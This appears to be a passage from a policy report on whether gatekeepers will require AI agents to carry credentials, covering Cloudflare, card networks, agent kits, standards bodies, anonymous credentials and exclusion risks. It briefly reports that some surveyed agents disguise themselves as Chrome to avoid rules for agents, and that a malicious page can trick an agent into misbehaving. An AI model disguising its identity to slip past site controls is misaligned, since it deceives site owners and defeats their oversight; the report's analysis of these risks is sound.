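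Cloudflare has also found it hard to block a crawler that its customers need. Google uses the same crawler for search and for AI, and Cloudflare's July plan would have blocked it on every site that refused AI training. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wondered whether Cloudflare had enough influence to make Google change. But by Weiss and colleagues' count, about 88 per cent of referral traffic comes from Google, so few publishers could accept the block.

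In August, Lee offered to let mixed-use crawlers keep their access if they respected a "no training" preference, let sites opt out of AI summaries, reported which pages they had made available for training, and showed publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's search results. In September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Google's crawler kept its access for search. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google and Apple honoured opt-outs from training, while Bing's support for opting out through robots.txt was still pending. Cloudflare won some promises of openness but gave up the block. Small operators lack the bargaining power of Google, Apple or Microsoft, so Cloudflare could probably impose a credential on their agents much more easily.

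Other infrastructure companies ask less of agents. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), changed its website firewall to allow agents with a valid Web Bot Auth signature by default. Akamai checks signatures but lets each site decide whether to allow, delay or block the visitor. In Vercel's *Bot Management* settings, the rules for AI bots are off until a customer turns them on, which fits the "neutral stance" that Gowrie attributed to the company in *Vercel Use Cases*. Cloudflare's customers could move to one of these companies if it became much stricter than they wanted.

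In the earlier example, paying $50 for a credential was worthwhile for the seller only if more than 10 per cent of buyers required one. If sites that use Cloudflare accounted for 20 per cent of agents' encounters, more than half of those sites would have to refuse agents without credentials to pass that threshold. The sites' owners make that choice, so Cloudflare has less power than its share of the web suggests.

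A site can charge unverified agents more instead of refusing them access. AWS (2026) says it has let site owners do this since June 2026, by setting one price for verified search crawlers and another for unverified agents. The site keeps some revenue from honest agents without credentials and gives them a reason to get credentials. Like paying verified sellers sooner, this can work even when few agents hold credentials. But an impostor who expects to steal more than the extra charge can pay it.

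### Card networks

Card networks see only card purchases, but every card purchase goes through them. According to its *Security and Trust* page, Visa vets the companies that supply agents, gives agents' purchases a separate identifier so that banks can apply different risk rules, and issues card tokens (stand-ins for the card number) that only a particular authorised agent can use. An agent outside Visa's programme can't use these tokens, but it can still type an ordinary card number into a checkout page, as its user would.

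Card networks got banks and shops to switch to chip cards by changing who paid for counterfeit fraud. They have published standards and launched programmes for agents, but it is much less clear who pays when something goes wrong. TinyFish gives the example of an agent with permission to spend up to $500 at travel merchants that books the wrong flight. The card was valid, the limit held, and the airline did nothing wrong. The usual dispute process depends on whether the cardholder authorised the payment, and here neither yes nor no is quite right. TinyFish reports that Visa's rules already call for payment instructions set by the cardholder and for keeping order confirmations for 120 days, but these records don't show how the agent interpreted the request, only what it bought.

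A signed mandate would supply some of the missing evidence. The networks' rules would determine whether it also changed who bears the loss. The payment processor Worldpay says the division of liability between merchant, bank and agent platform is largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud. Visa lists liability for purchases with no human present among the areas that need new models. The Paypers reports a similar warning from Chargebacks911, which handles disputes and so has an interest in the problem. EMVCo, the body behind the chip standard, has set up a task force on agent payments.

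The chip rule worked by threatening to make shops pay for disputed purchases. That threat wouldn't work online, where merchants generally pay already, so the networks would have to offer them relief instead. For example, they could make the bank pay for a disputed agent purchase if the merchant had checked a valid mandate. Merchants would then have a reason to ask for mandates, which would give the makers of shopping agents a reason to supply them.

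Such a rule would still be harder to apply than the one for chips. An online shop often can't tell whether a customer is an agent or a person, so it may not know when to ask for a mandate, whereas a terminal can tell a chip from a magnetic stripe. Counterfeiting is also easier to define than a misunderstanding about a flight. A rule limited to clear breaches, such as a price above the signed limit, would avoid most disputes.

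The card networks also have reason not to be too strict, because they are competing for this business. In March 2026 Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework, and Visa expanded its own programme worldwide in April. Agents also have other ways to pay. AWS's charging system, for example, pays site owners in stablecoins, a kind of digital currency. The impostor in the bearing offer wants a transfer to a new bank account, which would not go through a card network.

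### Makers of agent software

Software companies already make signing easy for some agents. In August 2025 Lee named the first four services that Cloudflare recognised as signed agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, and the browsing platforms Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's own browsing service also signs requests. DataDome, a bot-detection vendor, writes that Amazon's platform for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, supports signing in preview. According to the security vendor Edge, Google signs requests from its browsing agent but not from its search crawler.

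All of these sign an agent's requests, usually without any work by the person using it. This resembles Cloudflare's free and automatic HTTPS, which spread widely among small sites. But signing by default only increases the number of credentials agents present. To do for agents what browsers did for the web, a kit would also have to check the other side's credentials by default and act when a check fails.

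Neither A2A nor MCP requires this, and a developer who installs AG2 and changes nothing gets an agent that accepts unsigned cards.

The makers of these kits have a good reason for lenient defaults. If a kit refused unsigned cards today, its agents could deal with hardly anyone, and developers would choose another kit. They could instead tighten the default in stages, much as Google did in Chrome:

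1. Check every signature and keep a record, without acting on the result.
2. Prefer a verified seller when two offers are equally good.
3. Ask a person before paying an unverified seller into a new account.
4. Refuse unverified sellers, once most honest ones hold credentials.

Only the last step turns honest sellers away. The third step would have been enough to stop the bearing fraud if the person had called the manufacturer.

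Kit makers would have less control than browser makers did, because developers can change a default or write their own software. But they are the only candidates whose software could examine the bearing offer whether it came by email, through A2A or over the web. Their defaults therefore matter more for dealings between agents than Cloudflare's rules do, even though nobody outside enforces those defaults.

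### Large buyers and marketplaces

A marketplace can refuse a seller's agent, and it already knows who many of its sellers are because it pays them. So it could tie an agent's key to a company it has identified, which a domain name alone can't do. The credential would be much less useful elsewhere unless other marketplaces agreed to accept it.

A large manufacturer could write a similar requirement into its supply contracts. This would protect it from anyone posing as an existing supplier, but not from a stranger offering a new part. Buyers also don't always use their power, as the Dutch government's tenders showed.

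Some online shops may prefer to know less about an agent's user. Galilee and colleagues describe Private Access Control Tokens, which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the shop platform Shopify. A site that already knows a customer, for instance from past purchases, issues a token that the customer's agent can present at other sites without revealing who the customer is. This may be enough for a shop to admit a visitor, but the pump maker has to know which company to hold to the deal.

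### Governments and standards bodies

Most public work on agents' credentials is still at the stage of drafts and discussion:

| Body | In force | Proposed or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Identity guidelines for natural persons | A demonstration project on agents inside companies |
| IETF | Voluntary standards for signing web requests and exchanging tokens | Web Bot Auth, and ways to record delegation between agents |
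| European Union | Strong authentication of customers for many payments | |
| US FCC | Signing of telephone calls on internet-based networks | Blocking unsigned calls on direct connections |
| UK competition authority | Google must give publishers control over AI uses of their content | Control for individual pages, due in March 2027 |

Nothing in the first two rows is binding on companies that sell through agents. The other three rows contain binding rules, but these cover payments, telephone calls and search, so a sales agent that offers bearings without a credential doesn't break any of them.

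The IETF discussed how to trace delegation at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, in a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore a problem before deciding whether to set up a working group. Its OAuth and workload identity groups also met jointly. Flanagan, who reported on the meetings, suspects that deciding when to use these mechanisms and how much information to pass along will be at least as hard as building them. An agreed format would help a gatekeeper, but the IETF can't require anyone to use it.

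The British rule shows how quickly a regulator can move one large company. PPC Land reports that in February 2026 Google said that letting sites opt out of its AI summaries without losing search visibility would be a major engineering project. The Competition and Markets Authority imposed its requirement on 3 June, and Google released a site-wide control the same day. The main obligations took legal force on 3 December. Google may have been building the control anyway, but the rule probably affected when it was released.

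A government that wanted agents to carry credentials could likewise start with a few large companies. It could require card networks to set liability rules for agent purchases, or require the biggest agent platforms to name the company responsible for each order. These rules would be far easier to supervise than a duty on every business that runs an agent, but they would miss agents that people run on their own machines, and probably many impostors.

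### Where the comparison with browsers holds and fails

Agents can change faster than older systems that needed new card terminals or telephone equipment. An agent platform can start signing for all its customers with one software release, and an agent can support two protocols at once while others catch up. So once someone with enough power requires a credential, the large platforms could probably comply within months. But if one marketplace or payment method requires too much, a developer can just as easily switch the agent to another.

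Agents also deal through many channels, whereas nearly every visit to a website went through a browser made by one of a handful of companies. The bearing offer could arrive as an email, an A2A message, a form on the ordering portal or a phone call from a synthetic voice. Cloudflare might see the form, and also the A2A message if the purchasing agent's address were behind its network. But an impostor could use whichever channel nobody checked.

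The comparison is weakest where an agent can pass as a person. An agent can avoid a rule for agents by identifying itself as Chrome, as six of the thirty agents in the 2025 survey did, whereas a website couldn't avoid Chrome's warning by pretending to be something else.

Let *a* be the share of sites that refuse an agent which identifies itself, and *d* the share that would detect and refuse the same agent in disguise. An operator that cares only about access will identify its agent if

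*a* < *d*.

Both *a* and *d* are uncertain. In October 2026, sites refused 17.7 per cent of requests that falsely claimed to come from Claude-User, and Anthropic's real fetcher failed to get 23 per cent of a sample of the refused pages. Multiplying these gives a rough *a* of 4 per cent. Cloudflare's detection caught one of seven browsing agents on a test site, which puts *d* at about 14 per cent. On these numbers, a well-known agent does better by identifying itself.

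That would change if more than about one site in seven blocked declared agents. Cloudflare's agent setting could push sites in this direction because it blocks verified agents along with the rest, which removes the benefit of declaring honestly. A site that wants agents to identify themselves should admit, or at least favour, those that do. Better detection would also help. So would the risk of removal from Cloudflare's list, which discourages disguise by companies with a reputation to protect, though not by impostors, who have no such reputation.

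### Will a gatekeeper emerge?

The main reason to expect a credential requirement is that only a few companies would have to act. Cloudflare already runs a list of approved bots for a fifth of the web, the card networks already register shopping agents, and a small number of companies run the best-known agents. Companies have also begun to agree on a method, since Cloudflare, AWS, Akamai and Visa all build on Web Bot Auth. They can start before most agents sign their requests, by offering better prices or protection in disputes to those that do. A large fraud by agents could also quickly persuade site owners and banks that refusing unsigned agents is worth the lost business.

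However, the companies with the most reach don't bear most of the losses, and they all compete for agents' business. Cloudflare softened its plan within two months of announcing it. Its customers decide whether to refuse agents, and some of them want more agents. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) even argues that an agent should inherit the access rights of the person it acts for. The gatekeepers' current checks also mostly identify a platform, while a buyer like the pump maker needs to know which company authorised the offer.

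Gatekeepers will probably require credentials for some activities well before others. Card purchases are the most likely to come first, because the card networks can reward merchants for checking and a mandate can be checked against a price. Visits to large websites are the next most likely, although a credential there may only prove that the visitor comes from a known platform. When two companies' agents deal directly and pay by bank transfer, none of today's gatekeepers covers the whole exchange. The pump maker would have to depend on its own supply contracts and on the defaults in its agent's software. A published rule that moves liability for agent purchases, or a widely used kit that checks signatures by default, would be a much better sign of change than another company joining a list of signers.

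## What would be lost if every agent had to carry a credential?

A universal rule would take away the impostor's easiest option, sending an offer with no credential. But it would also apply to every harmless errand that agents run for honest people, and many of those people would lose something.

### What an agent's identity gives away

Flanagan argues that agents can reveal more than web browsing does, using an example similar to this one. Suppose the pump maker's engineer is applying for a job with a competitor and asks her agent to find a flight to the interview. She has a medical condition that rules out some flights. If she browsed for herself, an airline would see which flights she looked at. Her agent's requests might also contain her budget, her condition and her wish to hide the trip from her employer.

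If the agent signs every request with the same key, an airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site could match their records of it without knowing its user's name. Any site where she logs in could then supply the name. Flanagan describes a risk rather than an observed case, but data brokers already combine people's browsing records in this way.

How much anonymity a person would lose depends on whose key her agent uses. If a browsing platform signs for all its customers with one key, websites can't tell from the key which customer an agent is working for. However, Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) reports that Amazon's AgentCore platform intends to move from a shared key to one for each customer, so that websites can tell customers apart. Cloudflare notes that this doesn't identify individual users. That is true for a customer with thousands of users, but a customer who is one person would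 have her own key, and websites could use it to tell her apart from everyone else.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

A credential can let its holder reveal some facts and keep the rest hidden. The issuer signs a list of fingerprints, one for each fact, with a random number mixed into each so that nobody can guess the hidden facts. The engineer reveals the facts a site needs, and the site checks that their fingerprints are on the signed list. She could prove that she is an adult without giving her date of birth. But if she shows the same signed list everywhere, sites can use it to identify her.

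Privacy Pass, a standard for anonymous tokens, solves this with signatures that the issuer makes without seeing what it signs. One version uses RSA. In simplified form, the issuer publishes the numbers *N* and *e* and keeps *d* secret, and all the arithmetic is modulo *N*:

1. The engineer's software picks a random token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ.
2. The issuer checks that she qualifies, raises this number to the power *d*, and returns the result, which equals *m*ᵈ × *r*.
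3. Her software divides by *r* and obtains *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on *m*.

The issuer never saw *m*, so it can't recognise the token when she spends it. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), the company's systems handle billions of such tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' network addresses.

Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, go further. Their draft grew out of the Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) that Cloudflare announced with the browser makers. In the engineer's case it would work as follows:

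1. A company that already knows her, such as one she pays for a subscription, gives her browser an endorsement.
2. The airline's site asks her agent for a credential. The browser proves that it holds an endorsement from one of the companies the site accepts, without showing which one.
3. The site issues a credential with a hidden balance.
4. At each visit, the agent proves that the balance is high enough. The site raises or lowers the balance and returns an updated credential, without learning the balance or recognising the agent from earlier visits.

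The airline would still learn a good deal about her trip:

| What the airline learns | Agent's own signing key | Credential with selected facts | MoLE credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her name | Only if the key's directory gives it | Only if she reveals it | No |
| That the same agent came yesterday | Yes | Yes, if it shows the same credential | No |
| That it also visited a rival airline | Yes, if the two compare keys | Yes, if they compare credentials | No |
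| Who vouched for her | Nobody has to | The issuer | Only that it was one of an accepted group |
| Her route, her dates and the agent's network address | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If she books, the airline gets her name and card details too. A site could also weaken her anonymity on purpose, for example by accepting credentials from only one issuer, which would reveal who had vouched for her.

### Anonymity against tracing and revocation

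Sites lose some of their defences when they can't recognise a visitor. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose that automated visitors prove they belong to an approved group. A site could then limit how many requests each member makes, or admit only groups that meet some condition, but it couldn't keep a list of banned members or audit what one of them had done. Rescorla and Barnes also acknowledge that a bot could collect several credentials if registration were cheap, and that some patterns of abuse, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, would become harder to detect.

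Revocation is awkward for a similar reason. If an issuer hands out 100 ordinary Privacy Pass tokens and the holder misbehaves after using two, the issuer can't cancel only the other 98. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) explains that the issuer would have to cancel everyone's tokens or put users' privacy at risk. The credential with a hidden balance largely fixes this, because the site can refuse to return an updated credential.

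But the site has to notice the misuse while it still holds the credential. If the airline discovers a week later that an agent made fifty false reservations, it can't tell which credential the agent used. It could hold credentials back until it had checked each visit, but then honest visitors would have to wait too.

Under this design, the engineer is also responsible for what her agent does. If a malicious page tricks the agent into misbehaving, she can lose access to every site that shares the same credential, and she might struggle to appeal to a site that doesn't know who she is.

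According to Cloudflare, a system can have only two of three properties, which are being decentralised, anonymous and accountable. The three are easier to combine if accountability means only that an agent can lose access, which is enough for a site that wants fewer requests. The pump maker, however, needs a company to claim against. Anonymous credentials therefore suit the engineer's flight search but not the bearing offer, where the manufacturer gives up little privacy by identifying itself because it already trades under its own name.

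### Who keeps the list?

Whoever decides which issuers and agents to accept can exclude rivals, charge for entry or favour its own products. Much of this criticism concerns Cloudflare, which approves agents for its customers' sites and also sells tools for running agents and taking payments from them. Agent Community argues that this lets Cloudflare both judge agents and control their access to sites, which helps its business more than an open system. *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (rud.is, 2026) accepts most of the cryptography but objects that nobody has settled who may issue tokens. It points out that several backers have commercial reasons to prefer few issuers.

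Websites could also abuse a credential requirement. EFF, a digital-rights group, fears that sites would use signatures to block competitors, dissidents and anyone who hadn't paid. Rescorla and Barnes give the examples of a housing site that blocks a bot looking for discrimination and a shop that blocks price comparison. One participant in a Web Bot Auth meeting expected the overall effect on the web to be negative (IETF minutes, 2025).

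Galilee and colleagues, writing for Cloudflare, reply that the company builds on open standards, that site owners choose their own partners, and that its own products get "no privileged path". These are a company's promises about itself, so they offer limited reassurance. Cloudflare's registry format is a more concrete answer. A registry is a plain list of the web addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can publish one, and a site can use several at once. For instance, a trade association could list its members' sales agents, and the pump maker's ordering portal could accept that list alongside Cloudflare's. A member supplier that Cloudflare had turned down could then still use the portal.

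This makes it easier to do without Cloudflare's list, but many site owners will probably keep whatever their provider supplies. Agents' operators also have reason to want few issuers, since each credential means another application. Rescorla and Barnes suggest copying the certificate authority system, in which applicants can choose among many issuers that follow one set of requirements. That seems the best compromise, because no single issuer can keep an agent out.

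Anonymous credentials also help. The shop in Rescorla and Barnes's example couldn't single out the price-comparison bot, because it would see only the group the bot belonged to. But Mozilla warns that if the issuer is hidden, sites can't see which issuers vouch for abusers and may stick to well-known ones, which could create new gatekeepers. It proposes that visitors send their issuer's identity in encrypted form, so that sites learn only a total score for each issuer.

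Leaving sites without controls isn't neutral either. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, observes that some bots have disproportionate power over the sites they visit.

### Who can't get a credential?

In the spare-parts example, requiring credentials becomes worthwhile for a buyer once about 81 per cent of honest sellers hold one. At that point, a buyer that meets 1,000 sellers turns away about 186 honest ones to keep out 20 impostors. This could ruin an honest seller that can't get a credential.

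The same can happen on the web without anyone deciding to require credentials. According to rud.is, tokens begin as a way to skip a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from bots), but a missing token gradually becomes a warning sign, until visitors without one mostly can't get in. It predicts the most harm to archives, news-feed readers, users of the anonymity network Tor, and researchers who scan the internet for weaknesses.

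Cloudflare concedes that a token requiring approved hardware would exclude people with older devices, and that one requiring an Apple or Google account would exclude users of other platforms. Both requirements, like a paid subscription, would presumably exclude a larger share of people in poorer countries. These are predictions, and too few sites require tokens for anyone to measure how many people they would exclude.

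Credentials can also help small operators. Nottingham notes that a bot on rented machines loses its reputation when its network address changes, but the bot can keep the same signing key when it moves. A developer who already has a web domain can publish such a key for almost nothing.

Free credentials don't screen out impostors, though, and fees do so only sometimes. Suppose an issuer charges a $100 fee (one of the conditions Rescorla and Barnes mention) and a site allows each member 1,000 requests a day. A scraper that wants a million requests a day would need 1,000 memberships, which would cost $100,000. The impostor in the bearing offer needs only one, and would pay $100 to steal the price of 4,000 bearings. A hobbyist would face the same fee and might give up. Fees therefore help against bulk abuse but do little against a single large fraud. To prevent that, an issuer has to check who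 the applicant is. A public company register could do this cheaply for small firms, since it already holds their details.

rud.is asks for two further protections, a right of appeal for anyone refused a token and a promise that sites will never penalise visitors without one. The right of appeal is practical. The promise would be very hard to enforce, because a busy site that serves token holders first is already making everyone else wait.

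### When a badge lowers someone's guard

A company with a valid credential can still cheat, as signed robocalls show. The credential can also create false assurance, making the other side less careful than it would have been without it.

Let *q* be the share of dishonest sellers among all sellers and *q*′ the share among those with a badge. Let *t* be the share of dishonest sellers that a buyer's other checks catch when there is no badge, and *t*′ the share they catch when there is one. If the loss per fraud is the same, the badge makes the buyer worse off when

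*q*′(1 − *t*′) > *q*(1 − *t*).

Suppose badges cut the share of dishonest sellers from 2 to 1 per cent. If the buyer's other checks catch 80 per cent of dishonest sellers who have no badge but only 50 per cent of those who have one, successful frauds rise from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of deals. A badge can therefore do harm even if the sellers who carry it are more honest.

There is little evidence that this happens with agents. The closest is the test by Mao and colleagues, in which final harm rose when they attested to one orchestrating model that identity labels were genuine. But those labels named a model family, not a company. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of people who approve an agent's purchases.

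Some vendors encourage the mistake of thinking a signature can show an agent's intentions. Browserbase, a browsing platform, wrote that Web Bot Auth would let it assert "the good intentions" of its customers' agents.

The pump maker can guard against false assurance by having ordinary software apply the same price and delivery checks to every seller, with or without a badge. Websites can keep checking how an agent behaves after they admit it. Cloudflare is moving from one-off risk assessments to continuous ones, but these can take into account how a visitor moves the cursor, so sites would have to watch visitors more closely.

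### Checks graded by risk

Websites can get most of what they want from agents' credentials without learning a name. Nottingham finds that a site can limit excessive traffic, or require payment or non-profit status, without knowing who runs a bot. The site does need an identity to keep lists of allowed and banned bots, or to admit its own security scanner. Requiring every agent to identify its principal would therefore reveal far more information than most sites could use.

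A graded policy asks for more proof as the possible loss grows:

| What the agent wants to do | What the other side asks for | Objections this meets | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public pages at a modest rate | Nothing | All four | Scrapers can spread their traffic over many addresses |
| Fetch pages in bulk | An anonymous credential from any of several issuers | Privacy, concentration | Archives and researchers may need a free issuer |
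| Sell a small order to a stranger | A credential, or payment only after delivery | Exclusion | Honest sellers without one wait for their money |
| Sell a large order or change a bank account | Proof of the company and the agent's authority, or a phone call to an independently sourced number | Exclusion, concentration | The seller has to identify itself |

False assurance needs the separate price and delivery checks in every row where money changes hands.

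The bearing offer belongs in the last row, so the impostor would face the strictest check. The engineer's agent could search for flights with an anonymous credential or none, and she would give her name only when booking.

These grades work only if sites base them on the damage a visitor could do. If a site bases them on how unusual it is to arrive without a token, its demands will rise as tokens spread, as in the ratchet described earlier. An archive that fetches a page once a month without a token can do no more damage when 95 per cent of visitors carry tokens than when 5 per cent do.
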